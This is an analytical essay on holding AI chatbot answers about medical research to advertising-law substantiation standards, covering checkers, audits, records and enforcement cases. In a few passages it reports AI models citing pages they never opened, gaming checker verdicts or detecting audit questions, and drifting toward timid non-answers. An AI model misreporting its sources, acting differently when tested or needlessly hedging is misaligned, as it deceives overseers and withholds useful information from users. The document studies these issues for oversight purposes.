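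Narrowing the claim about X could produce "In one trial, blood pressure fell more with X in 44 people over 60." This accurately describes the subgroup but omits that the trial missed its primary outcome, so readers will probably conclude that the trial succeeded. The checker should therefore send every rewritten sentence back to the first step. It would withhold this version too, but could pass "In a 12-week trial of 120 adults, X did not lower blood pressure significantly more than a placebo."

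Singha Roy and colleagues tested a simpler way to narrow claims. They gave two models the full text of the documents cited in the models' reports and instructed them to match each claim to the evidence. The share of claims that were materially overstated fell from 29% to 12% for GPT Luna 5.6 and from 61% to 25% for Claude Sonnet 5. The documents or the instructions alone helped much less. A model has to read about a limitation before it can include it, but it may still leave it out.

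### A fixed reference or an open literature

With a fixed reference, the checker could skip the two steps that require the most judgment about research. If X were an approved drug, its FDA label would state which patients it helps and at what dose. The checker would still need to interpret the draft sentence, but it could read the evidence levels from the label. The EU list and EFSA's opinions could serve the same purpose for food.

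*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI judges with and without an answer key. Researchers planted errors in scientific papers and had three models judge whether AI-written reviews had caught them. These models could consult a record of the planted errors, and their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. A similar panel of three models judged whether criticisms of unaltered papers were valid. It had no answer key, and its verdicts correlated at 0.32 to 0.58.

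Errors also accumulate over the steps. If a checker were right 90% of the time at each of four steps (extracting, finding, grading and comparing), and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only 66% of the time (0.9⁴). If a fixed reference replaced finding and grading, it would get the remaining two right 81% of the time (0.9²).

Most research questions have no official answer, and a label can be out of date. But a model can often make a narrower claim that can be checked against a fixed source. Checking "X lowers blood pressure" requires a review of the whole literature, whereas checking "this trial found no significant difference" requires only the paper. The checker could use a label, an EFSA opinion or a recent systematic review where one exists, and otherwise limit the model to describing individual studies. Limiting the model this way works only if the checker reads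 each study's results and not just the abstract, which may contain spin.

### How many alarms would be right

Even an accurate checker can produce mostly false alarms if few claims are overstated. Suppose a model writes 1,000 claims and 50 of them are overstated. A checker with 90% sensitivity catches 45 of those 50. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 95 of the 950 sound claims. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or about 32%, are correct.

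The result depends heavily on how common overstatement is, as the next table shows for the same checker.

| Share of claims that are overstated | Alarms per 1,000 claims | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 140 | 45 | 32% |
| 22% | 276 | 198 | 72% |
| 50% | 500 | 450 | 90% |

Singha Roy and colleagues found material overstatement in at least about a fifth of the claims for every system and question set they tested. They examined only the main conclusions of long reports, so the share would probably be lower among all the sentences a chatbot writes. When their judge model flagged a claim, a human annotator agreed 62% of the time.

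Checking only the main conclusions would therefore make each alarm more reliable. Higher specificity would also help, but a checker with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.5% for 90% of its alarms to be right when 5% of claims are overstated. Nobody could confirm that figure using human annotators who disagree on more than 10% of claims.

A second check could also remove many false alarms. If another checker with the same accuracy reviewed the 140 flagged claims and made independent errors, it would confirm about 41 of the 45 correct alarms and only about 10 of the 95 false ones. The share of correct alarms would rise to 81%, but the two checks together would miss about 10 of the 50 overstated claims.

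The second checker must be different from the first, such as another model or a human reviewer. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged each of 774 agents' reports eight times to check whether the agent had claimed to read more than it had. A single verdict matched the majority of the eight 97.7% of the time. This consistency makes results reproducible, but it also means a second run will usually repeat the first one's mistakes.

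The wording of the request also matters. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that every model it tested produced some criticism whenever researchers asked it to review a claim. In a sample of 100 reviews of flawed claims, a human annotator judged that 56 raised concerns but missed the actual flaw. A checker asked "What is wrong with this sentence?" will probably criticize even a sound one. It would be better to ask for the claim's level on each dimension, with a passage from the evidence to justify each level.

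The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If the system only rereads the paper, 95 false alarms waste some computing time. If it automatically adds a hedge to each flagged claim, it would weaken 95 sound claims to correct 45 bad ones.

### What developers' own rules require

AI developers have published rules for how their models should behave, and these cover honesty and uncertainty. OpenAI announced the October 2026 version of its rules, the Model Spec, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. This version has five core values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes this value as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about."

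Some parts of the Spec are easier to override than others. In the early 2025 version, "Do not lie" was a user-level rule and "Express uncertainty" only a guideline, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that guidelines are still weak defaults, which context can override without an explicit instruction. If expressing uncertainty remains a guideline, a user who asks for a short, upbeat summary might lose the caveats without asking the model to drop them.

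Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) describes the character the company wants its model to have. The model should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest," and *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* notes that the constitution lists being calibrated as part of honesty. A calibrated speaker's confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true.

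Calibration differs from substantiation because a model could be calibrated over thousands of medical claims and still have read nothing about the claim it gives a user. Under the FTC's rule, an advertiser who guesses breaks the law even if the guess is correct. Calibration can also be measured only over many claims, whereas a substantiation rule can be used to test a single sentence. Calibration could still help with substantiation, since a calibrated model would be better at predicting which of its claims need a search.

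Developers already test whether their models follow such documents. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests for its Model Spec, whose default behaviors cover honesty and factuality. A developer could add substantiation to such tests by collecting studies, having experts agree on the evidence level for each dimension, and measuring how often the model's summaries claim more than that level supports. Peters and Chin-Yee propose a simpler benchmark that counts shifts to generic claims, the present tense and advice. Testers could apply this benchmark more consistently, but it would penalize some broad sentences that the evidence supports.

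### The reward for timid answers

A rule that penalizes only overstatement gives a perfect score to a model that answers every question with "More research is needed." Companies have little reason to undersell their products, but a model's training could easily push it towards noncommittal answers that always pass. Someone who reads that an established blood pressure drug "may" work could stop taking it.

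Peters and Chin-Yee's figures show why testers should count both kinds of error, broadening a conclusion and narrowing it. GPT-4 Turbo broadened 41 of 200 conclusions and narrowed 8, while Claude 2 broadened 10 and narrowed 13. A test for overstatement alone would have missed most of Claude 2's changes. They also suggest that developers add hidden instructions to make models report results in the past tense. This would prevent some overstatement but also narrow general claims that many large trials support.

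The specification therefore needs a second rule, against understatement. The checker should look for overstatement in each sentence but for understatement only in the answer as a whole, because a good answer may describe one small trial before giving a general conclusion. An answer is understated if none of its sentences makes as strong a claim as the evidence supports on the user's question. "The research on X is unclear" would pass the first rule and arguably fail the second, because the trial supports a more useful statement, that X did not significantly beat a placebo.

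*Beyond Precision* (2026) offers a way to measure this by scoring an answer on how many of its claims the evidence supports and how many of the relevant facts it includes, with more weight for important facts. An answer with almost no content would score well on the first measure but badly on the second. For X, the missed primary outcome should count far more than the trial's length.

Developers could also change the incentives in training. The Decoder describes an OpenAI proposal for tests that penalize wrong answers but not "I don't know." If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses three, answering raises the expected score only when the model has more than a 75% chance of being right. A model that never answers would score zero, which is less than a model would score by answering when it has good grounds. For research summaries, the tester could reward claims that match the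 strength of the evidence and deduct more for overstating it than for understating it.

There is some evidence that a model can be careful without becoming less useful. When Singha Roy and colleagues combined documents with instructions, the reports became longer and contained only slightly fewer conclusions. In a separate test, the models revised their reports after receiving the cited documents. Scores on an expert-written list of what a good report should contain rose by 4.1 points for Luna and 9.7 for Sonnet 5. The revised reports were more than twice as long, which may have helped. But revising without the documents also made the reports at least 50% longer, and the scores barely rose.

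*Claude's Constitution*, an online summary of Anthropic's document of the same name, quotes the original's warning that being "too unhelpful or overly cautious" is as real a risk as being harmful or dishonest. A tester would still need to decide how many cautious omissions are as bad as one overstatement. That number should probably vary with the question, since a missed warning about a drug can do more harm than a vague sentence about coffee.

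### Context that a checker lacks

The legal tests depend on what a text conveys to its audience, but a checker may see only one sentence. "X lowers blood pressure in older adults" means something different to a pharmacologist who has just read the paper than to a patient who has asked whether to stop taking medication. In the patient's conversation, the sentence could imply that X is a substitute for treatment, although its wording doesn't include that claim.

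The obvious fix is to give the checker the whole conversation, which would also help it assess answers adapted to the user. Newsroom America reports that the new Model Spec explains how models should use conversations and stored memories to understand what people want. A model might therefore shorten an explanation because it has a record that the user is a doctor, and a checker without that record could wrongly flag the answer. Sharing the record would expose more personal information to another system, so a developer might pass on only the relevant fact, such as the user's profession.

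When the audience is unknown, the checker could treat the reader as a member of the public. This default would make some answers to experts longer than necessary, but it would protect lay readers, who are less likely than scientists to infer limits that an answer omits.

Developers could settle some questions about implied claims by running copy tests, which measure what readers take a text to claim, on common types of summary. The checker could then use the results as a fixed reference for similar sentences. Suppose 30% of readers still concluded that X works in people over 60 after reading a summary that gave the trial's main result first. That would exceed the FTC's usual threshold for a misleading advertisement, so the checker should fail summaries with that structure.

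## How substantiation rules are enforced, and what could carry over to AI

A developer could adopt a substantiation standard voluntarily, but users could not easily tell whether its models met the standard. Buyers of medicines and foods have the same problem, which governments address with several kinds of enforcement. These differ in who examines a claim and when, who has to prove what, and how much a company loses if it breaks the rules.

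### Who checks a claim, and when

The EU approves health claims in advance, so national inspectors only have to check the package against the official list and its conditions, without reading any studies.

Drug companies in the United States send the FDA their promotional pieces, with Form 2253, when they first use them. The FDA received more than 150,000 pieces in 2024, according to *The Brief Summary* (2025), a newsletter from its office that oversees drug promotion. Agency staff do not necessarily read each piece closely. Levy and Koblitz (2026), in *OPDP Issues Its 20th and 21st Untitled Letters for 2026 (yawn)*, describe a July 2026 letter about a video for the TOBI Podhaler, an inhaled drug for cystic fibrosis. The FDA objected to the suggestion that patients could use it "in the car" or "anywhere," because preparing a dose requires good light and a steady surface. The video's identification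 number suggests that it had been in use since 2022.

FDA staff review some material earlier. A company launching a drug may ask for comments on its main advertisements, and the agency aims to reply within 45 days, according to FDA's *Office of Prescription Drug Promotion (OPDP) Metrics*. Companies do not always act on the comments. In March 2025 the FDA objected to survival figures on a website for Lytgobi, a bile duct cancer drug, and noted that it had raised similar concerns with the manufacturer in 2022, Covington reports. Staff also take complaints from doctors, consumers, law firms and other drug companies.

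Advertisers do not file anything with the FTC, so its staff have to notice a claim or receive a complaint, and then demand the evidence. The agency used to send the same demand publicly to many companies in an industry, which it called "rounds." In its 1984 policy statement, the FTC concluded that rounds had been costly for everyone and had achieved little that individual cases did not. It switched to private requests to single companies, so the public rarely hears of an investigation before it ends.

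### Who has to prove what

The FTC has to show only that a company's evidence was inadequate, but most private parties have to show that the claim itself is false or misleading.

A competitor can sue under the Lanham Act, a 1946 federal law on trademarks and false advertising. The competitor must prove that the advertisement is false or misleading and that it has lost business, or probably will. A competitor suing over "X lowers blood pressure after 60" could not use the small trial to prove the claim false. "Clinically shown to lower blood pressure after 60" is easier to attack because US courts treat a claim that cites tests as false if those tests do not establish what the advertisement says. The competitor could therefore win by pointing to the missed primary outcome and the eight subgroups.

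Consumers cannot sue under the Lanham Act or the FTC Act. They can sue under state law, but they usually have to prove that a claim is false or misleading. In a 2003 case about homeopathic remedies, a California appeals court refused to make the seller prove its claims to a private plaintiff, because state law lets only public officials demand substantiation.

The type of case also affects which evidence counts. The FTC notes in its policy statement that the date of the evidence does not matter when the charge is falsity. A company facing a Lanham Act suit could therefore rely on a trial that it finished after the advertisement ran.

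The National Advertising Division (NAD), which the US advertising industry set up in 1971 as a self-regulatory body, puts the burden back on the advertiser to show that it had a reasonable basis for its claims. Most of the complaints it hears come from competitors. NAD can only recommend changes, but it refers companies that refuse to cooperate to the FTC. The FTC has warned that approval from a self-regulatory body does not automatically protect a company, and that an unfavorable finding does not automatically lead to a case.

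| Route | Who usually starts it | What they must show | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU health claims | National authority, competitor or trade association | The claim is not on the list, or breaks its conditions | Order to stop, sometimes a fine |
| FDA | FDA staff | The promotion conflicts with the label or lacks adequate evidence | Letter |
| FTC | FTC staff | The company lacked adequate evidence when it made the claim | Order, sometimes money |
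| Lanham Act | Competitor | The claim is false or misleading and harms its business | Injunction or damages |
| State consumer law | Buyer | The claim is false or misleading | Refunds, often in a settlement |
| NAD | Competitor | Nothing at first, because the advertiser must support its claim | Recommendation |

### What a company can lose

A company has 15 days to respond to an untitled letter from the FDA, according to Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA continues its crackdown on drug advertising with three untitled letters*. Neither an untitled letter nor a warning letter carries a fine, and some companies repeat the offense. Covington reports that Sprout Pharmaceuticals received a warning letter in 2020 about Addyi, a drug for low sexual desire in women. It received another in 2025, after its chief executive promoted the drug on social media without mentioning any risks. The company had also failed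 to file the post.

The government can go to court over misbranding, and companies can end up paying very large sums. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline agreed to pay $3 billion to settle charges that included promoting two antidepressants for unapproved uses. Prosecutors reserve such cases for long promotional campaigns rather than single exaggerated sentences.

An FTC order usually bars a company from repeating a claim without evidence, and often covers similar claims for its other products. The agency occasionally requires corrective advertising too. In the 1970s it ordered the maker of Listerine mouthwash to state in its next $10 million of advertisements that the product does not help prevent colds or sore throats. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the order in 1977.

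For decades the FTC also obtained money through section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it ask a federal court for an injunction. Abbott (2014), in *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, recounts that the agency used this tool only for clear fraud until 2011, when it began using it against national advertisers whose claims lacked adequate evidence. The shoe company Skechers, for example, paid $40 million over claims about "muscle toning" shoes. Abbott objected that these cases depend on complicated science and involve products that people have other reasons to buy. A company that fears having to pay a huge refund may keep quiet about a real benefit.

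The Supreme Court unanimously held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), a case about a payday lender, that the FTC's power to seek an injunction does not include a power to obtain refunds, which ended the agency's practice of using it that way. The FTC can still recover money for consumers, but it generally has to win an administrative case first and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The conduct of a company that sincerely overrates a weak trial may not meet that standard.

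The FTC can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation mainly when a company breaks an existing order or a specific rule, or knows that the FTC has already ruled the same conduct unlawful. In April 2023, the agency sent about 670 companies notices of its past decisions on unsubstantiated claims, so that they could not later claim ignorance. State officials have their own powers, which is one reason New York's part in the Prevagen case matters. The process can also be slow. The FTC and New York sued over Prevagen in 2017 and did not get an injunction until 2024.

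### How often the FDA acts

The number of FDA letters about drug promotion has fallen and risen far more than the amount of promotion. The figures below come from FDAnews' *OPDP Enforcement Letters in 2017 Hit Record Low* (2018), the FDA's newsletters, including *The Brief Summary* (2023) and FDA (2024), and King & Spalding's *2025 Year in Review* (2026). The last row uses Levy and Koblitz's count.

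| Year | Letters | Promotional pieces filed |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 156 | Not given |
| 2017 | 4 | Not given |
| 2022 | 4 | Over 140,000 |
| 2023 | 5 | Over 139,000 |
| 2024 | 5 | Over 150,000 |
| 2025 | 74, to manufacturers | Not given |
| 2026, to July 28 | 21, untitled letters only | Not given |

In 2024, the FDA sent about one letter for every 30,000 pieces it received. If companies filed as many pieces in 2025, the rate rose to about one in 2,000. In 2025, 69 of the 74 letters were dated on or after September 9, when the crackdown began.

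Published counts for that day differ because they cover different recipients. The FDA announced about 100 cease-and-desist letters and thousands of general warnings. Sidley counted more than 60 letters to makers of approved drugs, and King & Spalding found another 58 about copies of weight-loss injections and drugs for erectile dysfunction. The FDA also said in its announcement that it sent no warning letters in 2024, which is correct but leaves out the five milder letters it sent that year.

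Advertisements can hardly have become 14 times worse between 2024 and 2025, so the surge in letters mostly reflects a decision to enforce the rules. The earlier low counts are therefore weak evidence of how many advertisements broke them. When the FDA office was sending few letters, the trade publication Pink Sheet raised the possibility that companies were following the rules. Catherine Gray, who ran the office, told the publication that letters were only one part of its work, alongside guidance and advice on drafts.

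The higher numbers do not show that the FDA is choosing the most harmful claims, either. Of the letters to manufacturers in 2025, 42 concerned television commercials. Industry lawyers Levy and Koblitz suspect that staff now have quotas, and they doubt that many minor objections will change companies' behavior. The pace has also slowed. In March 2026 Sidley expected more than 50 letters for the year, but the FDA had sent 21 by late July, a rate of about 37 a year. Covington's *FDA Advertising and Promotion Enforcement Activities Update* (2026) lists ten untitled letters and no warning letters for the second quarter.

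Some letters concern statements made outside paid advertisements. RAPS's *FDA hands Arcutis an untitled letter for Good Morning America segment* describes a television appearance in which the gymnast Simone Biles, a spokesperson for Arcutis, praised its drug Zoryve without mentioning risks. In 2025 the FDA sent warning letters to Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk about an Oprah Winfrey special on weight loss that neither company had sponsored. King & Spalding point out that the agency held the companies responsible for remarks by doctors who had received money from them but seemed to be speaking for themselves.

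The FDA announced in September 2025 that it was already using AI to find and review drug advertisements, but gave no error rates. Software could read all 150,000 pieces, which the staff evidently cannot. But if, for example, 5% of the pieces were misleading and the software had 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, it would flag 21,000 pieces, 14,250 of them wrongly. Staff would still have to decide which of the 21,000 deserved a letter.

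### How many advertisements mislead

Researchers can measure compliance more directly by having experts check a sample of advertisements. *Quality of Pharmaceutical Advertisements in Medical Journals*, a systematic review, describes several such studies. In Australia, the share of advertisements that reviewers judged misleading fell from 31% in 1986 and 1987 to 16% in 1989 and 8% in 1994, though a different researcher led the last study. An international comparison found 25% in Brazil, 30% in Italy, 38% in Pakistan and 50% in Finland. These figures may not be comparable, because each country had its own evaluator and the study did not define "misleading."

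Failure rates depend on whether auditors score individual claims or whole advertisements. In *A Critical Analysis of Claims and Their Authenticity*, Randhawa, Singh and colleagues (2015) checked 209 claims in 50 drug brochures from a hospital in Amritsar, India. They rated 46% true, 21% false, 16% vague, 10% controversial and 7% exaggerated. If they had failed every brochure with at least one bad claim, far more than 21% of the brochures would probably have failed. Auditors of AI answers would also have to choose between scoring each claim and scoring the whole answer.

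Evidence from Europe is patchier. *Advertisements for prescription-free drugs and dietary supplements in the Deutsche Apotheker Zeitung*, a study of a German pharmacists' journal, cites a 2004 analysis in which about 94% of drug makers' advertising material had no scientific basis. That analysis covered medicines and predates the EU health claims regulation. In September 2017, national authorities checked nearly 1,100 websites in the EU's first coordinated review of online food sales and found 779 offers that clearly broke the law. They looked for certain unapproved ingredients and for supplements that claimed to treat disease, so the result is not a compliance rate for ordinary health claims, but it does show that requiring advance approval does not keep unapproved claims off the market.

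### What a ban can keep from consumers

Critics of strict rules often cite Kellogg's All-Bran campaign. In October 1984 the company began advertising that the cereal was high in fiber and that the National Cancer Institute had linked fiber to a lower risk of cancer. The cereal's labels broke an FDA ban on health claims for food. According to Abbott, the FDA threatened to seize the cereal but backed down when the FTC and the institute defended Kellogg.

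In *Health Claims in Advertising and Labeling*, the FTC economists Ippolito and Mathios (1989) compared cereal choices before and after advertisers began promoting fiber's health benefits. From 1978 to 1984, when only government and general sources publicized these benefits, shoppers did not move towards high-fiber cereals. Between 1985 and 1987, the average fiber content of the cereal people bought rose by 7%. They estimated that advertising led about 2 million more households to eat high-fiber cereal.

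The change was greatest among groups that had eaten the least fiber. The share of nonwhite women eating cereals with more than 2 grams of fiber per ounce rose from 0.65% in 1985 to 4.36% in 1986. Among smokers, the share rose from 3.2% to 5.4%, while among nonsmokers it hardly changed. People did not end up eating much more salt or fat. Mathios and Ippolito's later review, *Health Claims in Food Advertising and Labeling*, adds survey results. Among people who had not finished high school, the share who had heard that fiber might help prevent cancer rose from 1.1% in 1984 to 18% in 1986.

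This is good evidence that advertising can spread health information where official advice has failed. It is weaker evidence about cause, because no comparison group went without the advertisements, and the economists acknowledge that other things may have changed at the same time. It also compares banning claims with allowing them, rather than a strict evidence standard with a loose one. Kellogg was repeating a government institute's advice, and the FTC's reasonable basis rule applied throughout.

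The science turned out to be less settled than the advertisements suggested. In 2000, two randomized trials found that neither a high-fiber diet nor a wheat bran supplement stopped colon polyps from coming back, although observational studies still link fiber with less colon cancer. If the advertisements were wrong, they probably did little harm, because bran is cheap, has other benefits and, unlike X, is unlikely to be taken in place of a medicine.

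### Approving AI answers in advance

Under the EU's model, an authority would have to approve each chatbot answer about research before the user saw it. EFSA took years to assess about 3,000 function claims. If a chatbot wrote 10 million answers a day, such as "X lowers blood pressure in older adults," and an expert needed ten minutes to review each one, the reviews would require about 208,000 experts working eight hours a day.

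A program would have to approve each draft, and it would also need the model's sources and the user's conversation. The developer holds all three. At five cents a check, 10 million checks a day would cost $500,000. The developer could also game the program by training its model on the program's verdicts, and the model might then learn phrases that pass or become so vague that nothing fails. An authority could instead approve model answers to a few thousand common health questions, but this list would have the same gaps and delays as the EU's.

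Approving a whole system for a stated use is more practical. An authority could give a system unpublished trials to summarize for patients, have experts grade the summaries and set a maximum rate of overstatement. Grading 2,000 summaries at 20 minutes each would take about 670 hours, no matter how many answers the system later wrote.

The burden depends instead on how often the system changes. Developers replace models within months and adjust the models' instructions and search tools more often. A less demanding version, modeled on Form 2253, would have developers file test results with each new release, though the Podhaler video suggests that problems can go unnoticed when nobody reads the filings.

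A developer could submit a cautious version and loosen it later, or avoid review by describing the product as something else. In February 2025, the FDA accused Exer Labs of avoiding review in this second way. According to Covington, the company marketed its product as exercise-measuring equipment, a category exempt from review, while advertising its AI as a way to screen and treat patients with Parkinson's disease. A chatbot maker could similarly call its product a general assistant even if millions of people asked it about medicines.

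### Requiring evidence for claims of reliability

The FTC's approach would apply to what a developer claims about its product. A company that advertises "accurate summaries of medical research" would need adequate test results before publishing that claim. Investigators would inspect the advertisement and the developer's test file, so the number of answers the product gives each day would hardly affect the amount of work involved. The FTC has already brought cases of this kind against AI companies.

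The simplest way for a developer to avoid such a duty is to make no explicit claim of accuracy. It could drop the word "accurate," add "AI can make mistakes" and leave the answers unchanged. Regulators could reply that a fluent answer with citations implies reliability even without a slogan, as pictures of white coats can imply scientific proof. That would be a new use of the net impression test, and it would need evidence of what users believe.

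A developer could also test its model five ways and publish only the best score, much as POM advertised its small study on arteries and left out two larger ones. The duty should therefore cover all relevant test results, including unfavorable ones, and the version of the system that people use.

### Auditing a sample of answers

An auditor can estimate how many of a chatbot's answers are overstated by checking a random sample. If 5% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 are overstated, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. The interval is about the same whether the chatbot writes 10 million answers a day or 10 billion. At 20 minutes per answer, the audit would take about 330 hours of expert time.

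An audit can also use a checking program that is too inaccurate to block individual sentences. If 5% of answers were overstated, a program with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag 14% of all answers. An auditor who knew these error rates could recover the true figure by calculating (0.14 − 0.10) ÷ (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05. The correction makes the estimate less precise, so the sample would have to be larger, but a program can check more answers with little extra effort.

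Random samples often miss rare dangers. If one answer in 10,000 contained a dangerous overstatement, the chatbot would give 1,000 such answers a day, but a random sample of 1,000 answers would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Auditors should therefore take extra samples from the riskiest questions, such as whether to stop a medicine.

The auditor must be able to choose the sample, because the developer holds the answers and could leave out difficult topics. If auditors instead sent their own questions, the developer might recognize them and answer more carefully, much as Volkswagen's cars detected emissions tests and ran cleaner during them. Sampling from logs of real conversations avoids this problem but exposes private medical questions, so the developer would first have to remove names and other identifying details.

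### Keeping records

A record-keeping rule would require the developer to save each answer with the model version, the pages it opened and the passages it relied on. An investigator could then check whether the system had evidence before it made a claim, which is the FTC's basic question. For example, records from Singha Roy and colleagues' tests of GPT Luna 5.6 would show that it never opened most of the pages it cited. A missing record could itself be a violation, even without proof that the answer was false.

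Storing the records is cheap. At 50 kilobytes per answer, 10 million answers a day would take up 500 gigabytes, and a year of them would cost a few thousand dollars a month to store at typical cloud prices. Privacy would be a bigger problem, since the records would reveal what people had asked about their health. A regulator could limit this problem by requiring full records only for health answers and having them deleted after a set period.

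A system could technically satisfy the rule by opening many pages and using none of them, or by attaching a supporting passage after it had written the sentence. Timestamps would reveal only the second practice. Records are therefore most useful when an auditor compares some of them with the answers.

### Letting competitors complain

AI companies have the skill and motive to find faults in each other's products, and they can test a rival's chatbot by asking it questions. They would pay for the work themselves, so a regulator's costs would not depend on the number of answers. But the companies cannot see a rival's records. Under a Lanham Act standard, they would also have to prove that an answer or advertisement was false and had lost them business, and an overstated sentence would seldom lose them any.

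A forum like NAD would work better, because the developer would have to produce its test results once a rival made a plausible complaint. Both sides could manipulate the process. A rival could ask the same question 1,000 times and submit the worst answer, so the forum should ask for a failure rate and the full list of questions. The developer could fix only its model's answers to the questions in the complaint. Competitors might also ignore a fault that all their models share, and overstatement seems to be one.

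### What should follow a failed audit

Advertising penalties would need adjusting for AI. If the law charged $50,000 for each overstated answer, a chatbot that gave 10 million answers a day and overstated 5% of them would owe $25 billion a day. It would make more sense to base fines on the audited rate of overstatement, missing records or failure to correct a known fault. Refunds are also a poor fit, because many users pay nothing and most subscribers use a chatbot for other things too.

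Corrective notices could work better for AI than they did for Listerine, whose maker had to address the whole public because it could not know who had seen its advertisements. A developer with good records could find the people who had received the sentence about X and tell them that the trial showed no clear effect overall. Users would start to ignore these notices if they received one for every small exaggeration, so developers should save them for answers that could change someone's treatment. The developer could also correct the model itself, but the auditor would then need a fresh sample, because the new version might overstate something else.

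## Whether existing law covers what AI systems say about research

US law requires a company that sells X to have evidence for a claim on its website such as "X lowers blood pressure in older adults." It probably does not require OpenAI, which does not sell X, to have evidence when the same claim appears in a ChatGPT answer. OpenAI does need evidence for what it advertises about ChatGPT. Until 2026, regulators concentrated on what AI companies claimed about their products and did not pursue them over the products' answers.

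### What companies claim about their AI

Workado sold an "AI Content Detector" for telling AI-generated text from human writing and advertised it as 98% accurate on all types of text from models such as ChatGPT and Claude. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the detector's developers had trained or fine-tuned it to classify only academic writing, but Workado's customers were submitting marketing copy. On non-academic AI-generated text, it was right about 53% of the time.

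The claim about X has a similar fault, because in both cases a company applied a result from a narrow group to a much wider one. The FTC alleged that the 98% figure was false, misleading or unsubstantiated, so it could have won by showing only that Workado lacked evidence for the figure, without examining how the detector classified particular customers' texts.

Under the FTC's final order of August 2025, Workado may advertise how well its detectors work only if it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes the claim. It must keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement. The proposed order also required it to post a description of its evidence online within a day of making a claim. Workado paid nothing, but each later violation could cost it up to $53,088.

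*FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that nobody has settled what counts as competent and reliable evidence of an AI system's performance. Medical researchers, by contrast, broadly agree on how to test a drug. To measure errors in research summaries, one developer might count changes of tense and another might use a judge model, and they could report very different error rates for the same system.

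A Texas case shows why the definition of an error matters. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' conditions and treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 per 100,000, which is the same threshold. Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton alleged that the figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

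Such a low rate is very hard to substantiate. If it refers to whole summaries, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 of them and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At 20 minutes each, that would take 100,000 hours. The figure would also mean little to a hospital that did not know what Pieces counted as severe. For example, changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia" overstates a doctor's finding, but one company might count it as a severe hallucination and another as a minor rewording.

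In a September 2024 settlement, Pieces agreed either to explain what any advertised metric means and how the company calculates it, or to hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces must also tell customers about known limitations, including the risk that an inaccurate summary could injure a patient. The company paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. It told HIPAA Journal that its hallucination rate was accurate and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement.

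A hospital could use these disclosures to choose a product, but they would not show a doctor whether a particular summary overstates a test result. The settlement does not require Pieces to have evidence for each sentence its software writes.

### Chatbots and advertisements that promote a product

A company remains responsible for its promotional claims when software writes them. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a customer because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

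The FDA has not yet adapted its drug promotion rules to chatbots. In March 2026, Eglovitch reported in *Experts offer tips for using AI for drug advertising and promotion* that two industry specialists said companies must develop their own practices because the agency had issued no guidance on the subject. Older documents still answer some questions. In 2014 draft guidance on social media and other interactive promotion, the FDA held a company responsible for content that it owns, controls, creates, influences or operates. A chatbot on a drug's website would clearly fall within that description. If it wrote "X lowers blood pressure in older adults," FDA staff could compare the sentence with the label as they would any advertisement.

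Filing promotional material with the FDA is harder for a chatbot, which may write thousands of new answers a day. For real-time discussions online, the 2014 draft let companies send a monthly list of the sites involved instead of every comment. The FDA could do the same for chatbots, but its staff would then have only the chatbot's web address, with no record of its answers.

In draft guidance from 2011, the FDA allowed companies to answer unprompted questions about unapproved uses. It expected medical or scientific staff who worked independently of the marketing department to write a truthful and balanced reply to the particular question. A promotional chatbot does not fit this description. If it also suggested questions to users, such as "Can X help with migraine?", the company could hardly argue that those questions were unprompted.

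A general assistant's answer about a drug is usually not the manufacturer's promotion. But a drug company might publish a balanced web page in the hope that chatbots will draw on it, and ChatGPT might then repeat the benefits without the risks. The page would be promotion that complies with the rules. The answer would break the fair balance rule in substance, but the company did not write it and OpenAI was not selling the drug. The FDA's word "influences" might cover a company that designed its page to produce such answers, though that would stretch guidance written for social media.

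Payment affects whether existing law covers what an AI system says. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay for space in ChatGPT but cannot influence its answers, and the company labels advertisements and separates them from the answer. *Advertising in AI Chatbots* (2026), by the advertising industry group NAI, reproduces an example from May 2026. A user asked for the best self-driving cars, and a Volkswagen advertisement appeared below the answer with a line repeating that advertisements do not influence answers.

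A company that advertises in ChatGPT needs evidence for the claims in its ads. If it could also pay for a recommendation in ChatGPT's answers, that recommendation would be advertising too, and the company would need evidence for it. OpenAI's promise that payment does not affect answers is an objective claim about ChatGPT, so OpenAI must have a reasonable basis for it.

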